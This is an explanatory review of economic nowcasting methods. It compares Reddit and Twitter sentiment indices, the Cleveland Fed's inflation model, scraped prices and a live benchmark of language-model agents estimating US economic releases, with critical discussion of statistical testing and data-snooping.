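Boss and colleagues repeated the test using only posts made up to 7, 14, 21 or 28 days before the end of the month. Adding later posts made the nowcasts more accurate up to about 14 days before the end, and made almost no difference after that. The smoothing probably explains this too. A nowcast made in the middle of the month is therefore nearly as accurate as one made at the end, and it is available two weeks earlier.

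### Results against newspapers, swaps and oil

The test covers every month from January 2018 to December 2023. The benchmark is an AR(1) model, which is the same equation without the posts and predicts each month's figure from the previous month's alone. The test also runs three other kinds of indicator through the same MIDAS regression as the Reddit series: sentiment indices from German, French, Italian and Spanish newspapers, the oil price, and inflation swaps. An inflation swap is a contract that exchanges a fixed rate for actual inflation, so its price reflects the inflation traders expect.

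The table gives each indicator's RMSFE relative to the benchmark. The last column is the difference between the two, in percentage points of the benchmark's error.

| Target | Best Reddit series | Its smoothing window | Best rival | Reddit's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.723 | 60 days | 0.850 (swap) | 12.7 |
| Core inflation | 0.844 | 365 days | 0.918 (swap) | 7.4 |
| Energy prices | 0.847 | 60 days | 0.997 (newspapers) | 15.0 |
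| Food prices | 0.679 | 365 days | 0.809 (newspapers) | 13.0 |
| Services prices | 0.889 | 365 days | 0.924 (swap) | 3.5 |
| Unemployment | 0.832 | 90 days | 0.912 (newspapers) | 8.0 |
| Unemployment, over 25 | 0.824 | 90 days | 0.888 (newspapers) | 6.4 |
| Unemployment, under 25 | 0.906 | 90 days | 0.962 (newspapers) | 5.6 |

Boss and colleagues say the lead over the next-best indicator ranges from at least 5 points, for youth unemployment, to 13 points, for food. But in their own results, the lead is 3.5 points for services and 15 points for energy, both outside that range.

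In absolute terms, Reddit data reduced the nowcast error much more for inflation than for unemployment. The best Reddit nowcast of headline inflation had an RMSFE of 0.36 percentage points, which implies about 0.50 for the benchmark. For the unemployment rate, the figures are 0.10 and about 0.12, a very small difference for a rate reported to one decimal place.

That comparison may understate how much posts could help nowcast unemployment, though. As Boss and colleagues explain in the earlier version, the test assumes that the nowcaster already knows last month's unemployment rate, but at the end of November the latest available figure is September's. With older data, both models would do worse and posts would help more.

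Boss and colleagues expected Reddit to work best for nowcasting what its fairly young users see for themselves, such as food prices, energy prices and youth unemployment. The result for food prices fits that expectation. But the index improved unemployment nowcasts more for people over 25 than for people under 25. That makes more sense if the index mostly reflects news that users share rather than their own experience.

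The study doesn't compare its nowcasts with a consensus forecast, which would be a harder test than an AR(1) model.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

Even a useless indicator will beat the benchmark in some periods by luck. Economists usually check for this with the *Diebold-Mariano test*, which compares the two models' squared errors month by month:

```
dₜ = (benchmark's error)² − (nowcast's error)²
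DM = average of dₜ / standard error of that average
```

If the nowcast is no better than the benchmark, DM should be above 1.64 only about 5% of the time. By this test, Reddit's improvement on the benchmark is significant at the 1% level for food prices, the 5% level for headline inflation and the 10% level for services. For unemployment, the improvement isn't significant even at the 10% level, although the RMSFE fell by 17%.

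A large improvement can fail the test if it comes from very few months. Suppose a nowcast has the same errors as the benchmark in 70 of 72 months and beats it by the same large amount in each of the other two. Doubling that amount doubles both the average of d and its standard error, so DM stays at about 1.4. With three such months, DM would be 1.8, which passes. The unemployment result resembles this example because most of the improvement came in a short period after the COVID-19 recession. When Boss and colleagues used absolute errors, which give less weight to large errors, the improvement in unemployment nowcasts was significant at the 10% level.

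In the earlier version, Boss and colleagues argue that the test is conservative in their case. If posts contained no information, the true β would be zero and the Reddit equation would be identical to the benchmark. But the estimated β would still differ a little from zero by chance, which would make the nowcasts slightly worse than the benchmark's on average. An indicator therefore shows an improvement only if its information helps the nowcasts more than its estimation error harms them. This argument holds for an indicator chosen in advance, but not for one chosen because it did well.

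### Choosing the best of 120 series

Each Reddit series depends on four choices: which comments to include (direct replies to the submission, or comments at any level that contain a keyword), whether to weight them by other users' votes, which of five thresholds to use, and which of six smoothing windows to use. That makes 2 × 2 × 5 × 6 = 120 series for each concept. The results table shows the series with the lowest error over 2018 to 2023, so Boss and colleagues selected the series on the same period they used to test it.

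*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) compares this problem to a newsletter scam. The sender tells half of a mailing list that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this each week with only those who got the correct prediction. After ten weeks, one reader in 1,024 has seen ten correct forecasts in a row. Likewise, if 120 useless indicators were independent and each had a 5% chance of passing a test, at least one would pass 99.8% of the time.

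The 120 Reddit series are far from independent, because they all come from the same threads, so the real danger is much smaller. White's method takes this similarity into account:

1. Calculate every series' average improvement on the benchmark, and note the largest.
2. Draw blocks of months at random from the test period to make an artificial one of the same length. Use the same months for every series, so that similar series stay similar.
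3. Recalculate each series' average improvement, subtract its actual average so that no series has a real advantage, and note the largest again.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The winner is significant at the 5% level if its actual improvement is larger than 95% of the artificial maxima.

Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Reality Checks and Comparisons of Nested Predictive Models*, point out that this procedure may not work if every candidate model contains the benchmark as a special case, as all the Reddit equations do. They instead generate artificial histories of the target in which only the benchmark's variables matter, run every candidate on each history, and record the best result. In one simulation with a predictor that really worked, a test using their method detected it in 43% of trials, while the same test using the older kind of resampling detected it in 6%. They prove that their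 method works for linear regressions, but Almon weights make a MIDAS regression nonlinear, so an analyst would have to adapt the method.

When Clark and McCracken compared 27 models of commodity prices with a simple benchmark, the most accurate model's improvement remained significant after they corrected for having tried so many models. The p-value was 1.6% on one of their four tests, though another found no significant improvement. Boss and colleagues don't report a correction of this kind.

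They do, however, publish the results for all 120 series, which are more informative than the winner's alone:

| | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Series that beat the benchmark | 119 of 120 | 104 of 120 |
| Series that beat the best rival | 97 of 120 | 29 of 120 |
| Average relative RMSFE | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Lowest relative RMSFE | 0.72 | 0.83 |

For inflation, a series picked at random would probably still have beaten the best swap. Most of the 23 series that did not beat it used the 365-day window. For unemployment, a series picked at random would most likely have done worse than the newspaper index, and would have improved on the benchmark by about 0.006 percentage points on average.

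The measures compared with Reddit also benefited somewhat from hindsight, since the results table shows the best of five swaps and the best of three newspaper indices. However, the Reddit measure was chosen from 120 attempts, which gave it more chances to fit well by luck.

Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, give another reason not to dismiss the inflation result. They show that searching through many models is much less likely to produce a false success in an out-of-sample test than in a test on the data used to fit the models, because useless extra variables make out-of-sample forecasts worse. In their example, a single model with four predictors has a 5% chance of a false success when tested on the data used to fit it. Someone would have to try 4,845 such models to reach the same chance out of sample. The protection is weaker for models with fewer predictors, and a Reddit equation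 adds only one series to the benchmark. They also warn that out-of-sample tests are "no panacea".

Boss and colleagues also tried choosing the smoothing window without hindsight, by picking each month the one that had worked best up to then. The RMSFE for headline inflation rose only from 0.36 to 0.37, still well below the roughly 0.42 for the best swap. For unemployment it rose from 0.10 to 0.11, about the same as the newspaper index, though the figures, rounded to two decimals, are too coarse to show which was better. This test covers only the window, so the thresholds and the rules for including and weighting comments would need the same test.

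The large number of series also weakens the study's main claim, that comments improve the signal. For every target, the best series with comments beat the best series without them. But there were 120 series with comments and only six without, one for each window, so there were twenty times as many chances for a series with comments to do well. The differences are also small, with an RMSFE of 0.36 against 0.37 for headline inflation and 0.44 against 0.47 for food. Boss and colleagues also gave Llama 3 each thread as a whole, which leaves no threshold or voting rule to choose. This did worse than submissions alone for energy prices (3.20 against 2.98) and the same to two decimal places for unemployment.

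An index of AI's effects on jobs would involve the same choices about the threshold, the window and how to treat comments. There is no official series to check the versions against, so an analyst could fix these choices before collecting any posts and publish the range of results across all the reasonable alternatives. If the range is wide, the index depends more on the analyst's choices than on the posts.

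### Turbulent months and calm ones

The 119 inflation series were all tested on the same 72 months, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 119 independent results would be. If one unusual episode made posts about inflation look useful, it would have done so for nearly every series. Neither of the corrections for searching would make up for the lack of other episodes.

Boss and colleagues looked for such episodes by adding up the squared errors over time and repeating the comparison with the benchmark over periods of about seven months. The best inflation series was significantly better than the benchmark around the end of 2022, when euro-area inflation peaked and began to fall. The best unemployment series was significantly better only around the COVID-19 recession. The researchers conclude that the unemployment results "seem to be driven by a few large shocks" that the AR(1) model missed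 badly.

An AR(1) model is particularly easy to beat when inflation keeps moving in one direction. Suppose ρ is close to 1 and inflation falls by one percentage point a month for six months. The model predicts almost no change each month, so it misses by about a point every time, and any series that points downward will improve on it. If the model's typical miss in the other 66 months is 0.3 points, those six months account for half of its total squared error. A benchmark that also used the latest change in inflation would have adapted faster, so beating it would have been better evidence.

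Nowcasts are arguably most useful in turbulent months, because inflation changes little in calm ones. Boss and colleagues note that their finding agrees with earlier research in which daily data helped most in times of turmoil. But the Reddit index was not the best early warning of the surge in inflation, as swaps were more accurate from the start of the pandemic through the first part of the high-inflation period. Reddit overtook them only once inflation was falling. Boss and colleagues take this to mean that sentiment changed faster among Reddit users than in financial markets. One reversal is weak evidence for that, especially as Llama 3 came out in 2024 and its training data may have included the fall in inflation, which could have affected how it labelled posts from 2022.

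The test also used current figures rather than vintages, the figures as published at the time. Boss and colleagues reply that agencies rarely revise inflation and unemployment rates, and that few Reddit posts disappear later. Their reply is more reassuring for inflation than for unemployment, where a revision of 0.1 percentage points would be as large as the nowcast's typical error.

### News topics chosen by a penalised regression

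A different way to deal with many candidates is to let the model choose among them using only past data. The MIDAS regressions of Babii and colleagues, which nowcast US GDP growth, do this with 118 series: 34 from the New York Fed's model, 8 financial series, and 76 that measure how much attention the *Wall Street Journal* gave to particular topics. With only 60 quarters of data for so many series, Babii and colleagues add a penalty for large coefficients, and choose the coefficients b that minimise:

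```
average squared error + 2λ · [ α·Σ|b| + (1 − α)·Σ‖b_G‖ ]
```

The first sum in the brackets adds up the absolute values of all the coefficients, which sets small ones to exactly zero. In the second sum, each group G contains all the coefficients for one series, and ‖b_G‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. This second sum tends to drop a whole series, including all its past values. A topic therefore stays in the model only if it reduces the errors by more than it adds to the penalty.

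λ sets how strict the penalty is, and α sets how it is divided between its two parts. To choose them, Babii and colleagues split the past data into five blocks, fitted the model on four, scored it on the fifth, and rotated the blocks. They repeated this for each quarter from the start of 2002 to mid-2017, so a quarter's outcome never influenced which series went into its nowcast. They also used vintages of the official data. The main Reddit results lack both precautions.

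The table shows the RMSFE relative to an AR(1) model.

| Time of the nowcast | Official data and surveys | With news topics and financial data added | New York Fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months before the quarter ends | 0.739 | 0.779 | 0.946 |
| One month before | 0.725 | 0.672 | 0.805 |
| End of the quarter | 0.701 | 0.696 | 0.707 |

The additional data reduced the error by 7% at one month, increased it at two months, and reduced it by less than 1% at the end of the quarter. The result at two months is disappointing, since text should help most early in a quarter. Babii and colleagues added the news topics and the financial series together, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 7% came from text. The median professional forecast, available at one month, had a relative RMSFE of 0.639, slightly lower than that of the model with all 118 series, but the difference was not significant.

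The method mattered far more than the additional data. With the same 118 series, including the news topics, a standard penalised regression had a relative RMSFE of 1.044 at one month, making it less accurate than the AR(1) model. This regression ignores the groups and estimates a separate coefficient for every past value.

As with the Reddit posts, the news and financial series helped most in a crisis, the recession of 2008 and 2009. When Babii and colleagues left that period out, the evidence that their model beat the New York Fed's nowcasts across all three horizons weakened only slightly, with the p-value rising from 0.042 to 0.056. This test covers the whole model, so it doesn't show that text was useful in calm years.

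In the 2025 version of their paper, Boss and colleagues mention this kind of variable selection as a possible extension. A penalised regression could choose among the Reddit series, newspaper indices and swaps each month, and the share of months in which it kept a Reddit series would show whether posts add anything to the other two. A simpler test would be to score the winning series, which the researchers named in August 2025, on the months since then, because data from those months could not have influenced which series they chose. They run a public dashboard with monthly forecasts for the euro area, but the test in their 2026 revision still ends in December 2023.

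## Tweets about inflation, daily prices and AI's effects on prices

The Reddit index estimates inflation from what people write about prices, whereas the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's model uses the prices themselves. *Nowcasting Inflation* (Knotek and Zaman, 2024) explains how the model estimates US inflation every business day from only ten data series, eight of them monthly, one weekly and one daily. A text index has to improve on this simple model to be worth using.

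Many of the prices that AI affects are posted, such as those for electricity, laptops and software subscriptions. An analyst can collect these prices directly instead of counting the people who complain about them.

### From oil prices to inflation in five steps

The Cleveland Fed (2023) describes the model in five parts:

1. Core inflation leaves out food and energy. The model assumes that each coming month will match the average of the previous 12.
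2. It forecasts food prices in the same way.
3. For gasoline, it combines current pump prices with the current oil price, which gives a hint of where pump prices are heading.
4. It combines core, food and gasoline prices into headline inflation, which covers everything consumers buy.
5. The Federal Reserve's preferred measure, the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, comes out about two weeks after the consumer price index (CPI). In between, the model uses the new CPI figure to estimate the PCE figure.

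Step 4 is a regression on past data. In simplified form:

```
headlineₜ = a + b₁·coreₜ + b₂·foodₜ + b₃·gasolineₜ
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model forecasts a rise this month of 0.25% in core prices and 0.2% in food prices, and that a is 0, b₁ is 0.8, b₂ is 0.14 and b₃ is 0.04. If gasoline prices don't change, the nowcast for headline inflation is 0.23%. If they rise by 10%, it is 0.63%. Gasoline has a small weight, but its price moves so much that it causes most of the monthly variation in headline inflation.

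Between monthly reports, only the oil and gasoline data change. The model's nowcast of annualised CPI inflation for the second quarter of 2022 rose from 7.9% on 1 April to 10.0% by 12 July, the day before the final data came out. The official figure was 10.5%. The core nowcast barely changed over the same period, from 6.4% to 6.3%, and the official core figure was 6.6%.

The core nowcast is designed to respond slowly. If monthly core inflation rose from 0.2% to 0.3% and stayed there, the nowcast would be only 0.21% after the first report and would take a year to catch up. On 1 April 2026, with a war pushing up prices, the model put CPI inflation over the previous year at 3.25% for March and 3.71% for April, while its estimate of core inflation fell slightly, from 2.60% to 2.56%. The latest CPI report then covered February, so the core nowcast contained no prices from March or April and couldn't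 have shown the war's impact. Kitco's *Cleveland Fed data shows war impacting headline inflation data* (2026) nevertheless reported that core prices "showed less of an impact".

The same limit would apply to AI's effects on prices. The model has no term for electricity, and computers and software are part of core inflation, so the daily nowcast wouldn't react to a jump in any of these prices until the official report included it.

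### The record against professional forecasters

Knotek and Zaman compared the model with the Blue Chip survey for 95 quarters, from the second quarter of 1999 to the end of 2022. They used only data available on the days the forecasters answered. For the last 38 quarters, they used the nowcasts the bank produced at the time. The table gives the RMSFE for quarterly CPI inflation, in percentage points at an annual rate.

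| Time of the Blue Chip survey | Cleveland Fed model | Blue Chip | Relative RMSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month of the quarter | 1.86 | 1.96 | 0.95 |
| Second month | 1.28 | 1.52 | 0.84 |
| Third month | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Month after the quarter | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

The difference in the first month isn't statistically significant, but the differences in the third month and after the quarter clearly are. The final Blue Chip survey takes place one to two weeks before the last CPI figure comes out, so a consensus forecast collected in the final days would be harder to beat.

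The second comparison was with the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. The model's RMSFE was 1.12 points for headline CPI inflation, compared with 1.51 for the survey. For core CPI inflation, where the comparison starts in 2007, the figures were 0.71 and 1.06. The relative improvement was larger for core inflation, but it wasn't significant.

Knotek and Zaman's separate results for the pandemic years show that about 95% of the model's advantage on core inflation, measured in squared errors, came from the 12 quarters of 2020 to 2022. In the other 52 quarters, its relative RMSFE was about 0.94 for core inflation and about 0.73 for headline inflation, so gasoline prices helped outside the pandemic too. The Reddit study could not show this for its index.

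The forecasters did better than the model at the end of 2022, when inflation began to ease. Part of the reason may be that a 12-month average would have been slow to fall while it still included the worst months of that year.

Adding more data has not helped much. In 2022, Todd Clark and colleagues built a machine-learning model with 150 series, and Knotek and Zaman report that it was about as accurate as their own ten-series model. Their earlier paper, *Nowcasting U.S. Headline and Core Inflation* (2015), found their model comparable to the Greenbook, the Federal Reserve Board staff's forecast.

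### Italian tweets and expected inflation

Tweets might be more useful for measuring what people expect prices to do, since no shop posts that. Surveys of expectations are usually monthly. Inflation swaps trade daily, but their prices also include compensation for risk. Angelico, Marcucci and colleagues (2022), in *Can we measure inflation expectations using Twitter?*, built a daily measure for Italy. One of them describes the method in a lecture, Marcucci (2021), *Using Twitter for Macroeconomic Indicators*:

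1. They collected 11.1 million Italian tweets from June 2013 to December 2019 that contained words such as "price", "inflation" or "expensive".
2. They sorted the tweets with latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic model. It treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. Of the 50 topics it found, one was about smartphone prices, for example, and two were about inflation. Because the results depend partly on chance, they ran the model three times and kept tweets that at least one run had selected. This left 1.53 million tweets, or 14%.
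3. They labelled two- and three-word phrases by hand. The main version has 233 phrases that signal rising prices, such as "prices rise", and 237 that signal falling ones, such as "in deflation".
4. They counted the tweets in each direction every day and combined the counts in several ways, including:

```
index = ln(up + 1) − ln(down + 1)
```

With 200 "up" tweets and 400 "down" tweets, the index is −0.69. If Twitter doubles in size and both counts double, the index stays at −0.69, but the difference between the counts goes from −200 to −400. The researchers then averaged the index over the previous 10, 30 or 60 days.

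They checked the index against a monthly survey of 2,000 households by Istat, Italy's statistical office, and against one-year inflation swaps. Four versions of the index explained 29% to 40% of the variation in the survey and 37% to 54% in the swaps. The corresponding correlations, about 0.54 to 0.74, are no higher than those between "jobs" tweets and consumer confidence in 2008 and 2009, which later disappeared.

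Two other tests are more convincing. In the first, past survey results, swaps, professional forecasts and recent inflation together explained 54.7% of the variation in the survey. Adding tweets raised this to 57.4%, so the tweets contained a little information that the other sources lacked. In the second, an out-of-sample test over 43 months, all 36 versions of the index improved on a forecast from the survey's own past values, so the result doesn't depend on having picked the best version afterwards. One month ahead, the errors were 3% to 11% smaller, with an average of 7%. Swaps made the forecast slightly worse, and Google searches made almost no difference.

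However, a tweet index available on the 15th is only about two weeks ahead of the survey results, because Istat interviews households in the first half of each month and publishes the results at the end of it. The sample also ends before the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022.

### Expected inflation, felt inflation or attention to the news

An index of tweets about inflation could measure how people expect prices to change, how they feel prices have already changed, or how much attention they pay to inflation news. These three usually move together, so they are hard to separate.

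Some details suggest that the Italian index partly reflects the news. The topic filter kept a retweet of Istat's estimate that prices had fallen by 0.1%, but it discarded a complaint that a subscription went up by 10% every year. The daily counts peak when Istat publishes figures or central bankers give speeches, and "journalist" tops Marcucci's list of the most frequent words in users' profiles. But news can't be the whole explanation, because the share of variation in swaps that the index explained rose from 37% to 43% in a version that filtered out the effect of such events.

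Few of the tweets are about the future. When the researchers restricted the index to tweets with verbs in the future tense, too few remained, and many of the most frequent phrases were idioms such as "will pay the price", which often has nothing to do with inflation.

The evidence that a tweet index can measure expectations is better for Germany. Born, Lamersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *From Tweets to Transactions*, built an index from German-language tweets that followed actual inflation closely and households' survey answers even more closely. It also improved short-run forecasts. After the central bank tightened policy, the index fell within about a week, mainly because of tweets by private individuals. If the index only counted news, it would probably have moved at least as much among media accounts.

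Born and colleagues also examined 117 million online purchases and found that households spent less on non-essential goods after the index rose. This suggests that the index, like the policy uncertainty index, tracks something people act on, though households may also cut back because prices have already gone up.

Correlations alone can't settle whether an index measures expected or actual inflation. Ayivodji's *High-Frequency Inflation Expectations from Big Data* (2024) uses 40 million Canadian tweets to build an index that has a correlation of 0.92 with households' expectations and 0.87 with actual inflation. The comparison covers only 35 quarters, probably too few to show that the index follows one more closely than the other. Yasin's *Estimating Daily US Inflation Expectations Using Twitter* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.89 with US survey data, but only for 2020 to 2022, a period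 with a single steep rise in inflation. Boss and colleagues report that the winning Reddit index correlated more closely with the prices that firms expected to charge (0.89) than with what consumers expected (0.69).

To separate the three, an analyst needs a period in which they diverged. Arndt (2024), in *Different Newspapers*, found one in German newspaper coverage from 2019. Inflation that year was mostly below the European Central Bank's target, but an index built from the tabloid *Bild* rose sharply. *Bild* was attacking negative interest rates on savings and presented even low inflation as a threat to those savings. The index correlated with households' inflation expectations at 0.53 to 0.82 but was only weakly related to actual inflation.

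An index from two broadsheets, made with the same language model and prompt, was more closely related to actual inflation than households' own expectations were. It was also better at predicting the inflation households felt they had experienced. Articles from one of the broadsheets cut the error in forecasting German inflation one month ahead by 12%, compared with 1% for *Bild*.

What an index measures therefore depends on whose words go into it. A Bundesbank study reported in Central Banking's *Bundesbank paper looks at German inflation expectations* found that people get a less realistic picture of current prices from social media than from traditional news. Posts may therefore be a reasonable source for expectations but a poor one for actual prices. An index of posts about AI raising or lowering prices would similarly measure beliefs about AI, which could change after a single widely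 read article.

### Prices from websites and tills

Web scraping avoids the problem because a program records the price of each product on retailers' websites every day, whether or not anyone is talking about it. If a laptop costs $800 on Monday and $840 on Tuesday, its price has risen by 5%, regardless of who posts on social media or how they write. The Billion Prices Project did this on a large scale, and the company PriceStats now publishes daily to weekly indexes based on the method.

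According to Knotek and Zaman, Aparicio and Bertolotto found that online prices greatly improved nowcasts of quarterly US inflation. For the current month's inflation, however, their model was not significantly more accurate than one using fuel prices. The same problem applies to text indexes, because fuel prices already capture much of what changes within a month.

Scraped prices also need weights, because a website shows what a product costs but not how many people buy it. Alvarez and Lein took the weights for Switzerland from daily debit card payments. Scanner data avoid this problem because they record actual purchases. Beck and colleagues turned millions of weekly German scanner records into 180 price indexes, which made their nowcasts of both total inflation and its components significantly more accurate. Researchers have also used online prices to follow food inflation in Poland and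 Turkey. All these sources need a lot of cleaning before they match official categories.

Some prices never appear on a website, such as rents in existing leases, prices in negotiated business contracts and freelancers' fees. The last two matter for tracking AI's effects on prices.

### Electricity

Each of AI's possible effects on prices would appear in a different official index. The table shows the CPI's delay for November 2026.

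| Possible effect of AI | US official index | Delay after the month ends | Earlier source of prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dearer electricity | CPI for electricity | 10 days | Utility tariffs, wholesale markets |
| Dearer memory chips | Producer prices for semiconductors, CPI for computers | About two weeks, 10 days | Chip market quotes, retailers' websites |
| Cheaper software and services | CPI for software, producer prices for software publishers | 10 days, about two weeks | Published price lists |
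| Higher demand, higher productivity | Core CPI, core PCE price index | 10 days, about a month | None |

Data centres use a lot of electricity, and where supply can't expand quickly enough, their demand raises the price for other customers on the same grid. If electricity makes up 2.5% of the CPI, a 10% rise in its price adds 0.25 percentage points to inflation. If data centres caused half of that rise, they account for about 0.13 points.

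The official index doesn't separate out data centres' effect on electricity prices, and other causes also had strong effects in 2026. A war that makes gas more expensive, for example, also makes electricity from gas-fired power stations more expensive. To isolate the effect of data centres, an analyst could compare electricity tariffs in areas where many have opened with those in areas that use similar fuels but have few data centres.

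Posts are unlikely to reveal a change in electricity prices first. US utilities usually need a regulator's approval to raise household rates, so the new price is public before it appears on bills. People also tend to post about their bill, which depends on how much electricity they use as well as its price. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours at 16 cents each pays $144. In a cold month it might use 1,125 and pay $180, a rise of 25% with no change in the price.

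### Memory chips

Data centres compete with makers of phones and laptops for memory chips. A shortage would first raise the prices that chip buyers pay, then the price of memory modules in shops, and later the price of finished computers, as manufacturers use up their stocks. The CPI for computers measures the last of these prices, so a daily record of module prices could give months of warning.

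People who build their own computers would probably post about a jump in module prices within hours. But they would be copying prices from retailers' websites, where a scraper could have recorded the price of every product at the same moment. Posts could still help an analyst decide which products to follow. The method in *Learning Inflation Narratives from Reddit* sorts posts by CPI component, so it could show which category is drawing more complaints.

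A manufacturer can also keep the price the same and put less memory in the machine. If an $800 laptop now comes with 8 gigabytes instead of 16, a scraper that records only prices shows no change. Official statisticians try to adjust for differences in quality, and a scraper could do the same if it also recorded specifications. Buyers' complaints might be the first sign that this adjustment is needed.

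Comparing component prices would help identify the cause. If memory became more expensive while screens and batteries did not, general inflation would be an unlikely explanation. But a fire at a chip factory would produce the same pattern as demand from data centres.

### Cheaper software and services

AI may lower the cost of writing software, translating documents or designing a logo. A scraper can track the price cuts that appear in published price lists, but many would not appear there. A software company can keep its list price and offer larger, unpublished discounts, and a freelance translator may accept a lower fee without advertising it. The software buyer or the translator might mention the new price on social media before any official index includes it.

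Official price indexes may miss some of the savings from AI altogether. Suppose someone who used to pay a translator $100 for a job now does it with a $20 chatbot subscription. That person saves $80, but a price index tracks the same service over time, so the index shows no fall if the translator still charges other customers $100. Posts about cancelling one service and using another could reveal this switch.

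Turning such posts into a price index would be hard. Few of them would state both the old and new prices, and freelancers who have lost income may be more likely to post than those who haven't. An analyst could use the posts to find occupations where fees seem to be falling, then ask a fixed panel of freelancers for their invoices every month. The business surveys that ask about AI could also ask whether firms had changed their prices because of it.

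### Productivity and demand

AI's broadest effects push prices in opposite directions. Building data centres raises demand for workers, materials and equipment, which pushes prices up, although importing equipment shifts some of that demand abroad. If AI lets firms produce more with the same staff, their costs fall, and competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers.

These effects are spread across thousands of prices, so they would appear only in broad measures such as core CPI or the core PCE price index. They would also be small compared with the errors in nowcasts. If AI raised productivity enough to lower inflation by 0.3 percentage points a year, the effect would be smaller than even the Cleveland Fed model's typical mid-quarter error of 0.7 points for quarterly core CPI inflation.

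AI's effect on prices is too diffuse for posts or scraped prices to isolate. Shoppers can see that a price has changed, but not that it would have risen by another 0.3% if a supplier hadn't automated its accounts. Economists could look for the effect by comparing prices in industries that adopted AI early with those in similar industries that adopted it late. Posts might help show when each industry adopted AI, but the prices would have to come from official indexes, scanners or websites.

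## Language models as nowcasters, and the problem of remembered data

The Cleveland Fed's model, like most nowcasting models, is a set of equations that economists fitted to past data. A language model with web search can estimate a figure from the latest statistics and news without such equations. In a live test called LiveMacroEval, Zhao and colleagues had four such models estimate sixteen US figures that were officially released between December 2025 and early May 2026. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. GPT-5 performed best, tying with the consensus forecast overall.

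Nowcasting for each month began in that month's last week and stopped at the official release. As a check, GPT-5 continued to produce estimates for five days after some releases. Its estimate of unemployment in March 2026 had been 4.40% to 4.45% before the release, and within a day of it the estimate settled at the official 4.3%. A test run after the release would have measured only how well the agent looks up the published figure.

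The agents produced hundreds of thousands of nowcasts, but these covered only about 50 official figures per agent, and at most five for any monthly indicator.

### The two scores

Percentage points of inflation and thousands of houses can't be added up directly. The LiveMacro Score therefore converts each nowcast into a predicted move in US share prices in the minutes around the release:

```
predicted move = β × (nowcast − consensus) / σ
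score = (C − M) / (C + M)
```

Here σ is the usual size of the consensus's miss, and β is how far share prices have typically moved after a miss of that size. M is the sum of the agent's squared errors in predicting the actual moves. C is the same sum for the consensus, which always predicts no move. A score of 0 means the agent did as well as the consensus, and 1 means its predictions were perfect.

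For consumer prices, β is a fall in share prices of about 0.11%. Suppose an agent's inflation nowcast is one σ above the consensus, and share prices then fall by 0.15%. The agent's error is 0.04 percentage points and the consensus error is 0.15, which gives the agent a score of 0.87. If share prices rise by 0.15% instead, the agent's score is −0.50.

This method gives the most weight to the figures that move markets most. Consumer prices get 33% of the weight and a survey of manufacturers gets 28%, while payrolls get 6% and the unemployment rate gets less than 1%. The overall tie is therefore weak evidence of how well the agents estimate employment.

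Every hour, the LiveBetting Score simulates a $1 bet on the prediction market Polymarket that the official figure will fall in the same range as the agent's nowcast. If shares in that range cost 11 cents each, $1 buys about nine, and each pays $1 if the bet is right. An agent earns most by being right before other traders are. But all of GPT-5's 1,423 bets in one GDP window depended on the same official figure, so they are far from independent.

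### Results by theme and for the labour market

GPT-5 had an overall LiveMacro Score of 0.004, which means its squared errors were about 0.8% smaller than the consensus's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Qwen3 both scored about −0.03. The smaller Qwen3 scored −0.12, the same as a simple time-series model. The table shows the two agents that led a theme.

| Theme | GPT-5 | Larger Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
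| Supply and production | 0.057 | −0.001 |
| Demand and inflation | −0.003 | −0.034 |
| Labour market | About 0 | −0.026 |
| Housing | −0.021 | 0.060 |

All the labour-market scores were within about 0.03 of zero. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to noise in the household survey behind the unemployment rate, which limits how accurate any nowcast of it can be.

Over the whole test, the average agent's payroll nowcasts did slightly worse than the consensus on the LiveMacro Score. The agents did better on plain error measures, though these were averaged over only two releases, February and March 2026. All four agents had smaller errors than the consensus on payrolls, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had smaller errors on unemployment.

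The bets on unemployment covered the same two months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, while GPT-5 and the Chicago Fed's model lost money. The consensus stayed close to the official rate but lost every bet, because a narrow miss pays nothing. The larger Qwen3 also lost every bet. Its nowcast stayed at 3.9% while the official rate was 4.3% to 4.4%. A live test prevents a model from remembering the answer, but the model can still rely on an outdated figure.

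In bets on consumer prices, the Cleveland Fed's model returned 92% on its stakes and the consensus returned 44%, while GPT-5 lost 40% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 72%. In bets on GDP, all four agents made money and three did better than GDPNow, but none did as well as the New York Fed.

The agents also shared some errors. Retail sales rose by 1.7% in March 2026. The consensus forecast was 1.4%, but all four agents predicted between 0.4% and 0.6%, so averaging their predictions would not have helped.

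### Whether the agents copied other forecasts

An agent that searches the web could simply find the consensus and repeat it. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is impossible in real time because Bloomberg sells its consensus only to subscribers. Yet for a later test they took the Bloomberg consensus from the public website Investing.com, which GPT-5 sometimes cited as a source. Their three direct tests are better evidence:

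1. An agent that copies should end up close to the consensus. The typical final nowcast was 0.42σ away, and the gap did not close as the release approached.
2. It should revise its nowcast when the consensus or a Federal Reserve nowcast changes. The typical correlation between daily changes was only 0.11, and half of the correlations were negative.
3. Its largest revisions should come soon after a Federal Reserve bank updates its nowcast. GPT-5's did not.

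GPT-5 would sometimes have been more accurate if it had copied the Cleveland Fed's nowcast, which is free online. On 1 April, the Cleveland Fed's nowcast of March 2026 inflation was already 3.25%, but GPT-5's typical nowcast over the next week was 2.5%. GPT-5's nowcast rose to about 3% on 8 April, when a report showed low petrol stocks and the Federal Reserve published minutes that warned of higher inflation. GPT-5's last nowcast was 3.3%, the same as the official figure.

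### Later live results

The tie did not hold for releases between 9 July and 7 August 2026. GPT-5 scored −0.118, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.080 on its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.020 when it worked as a team, in which one agent researched each figure, another checked it independently and a third reconciled their results.

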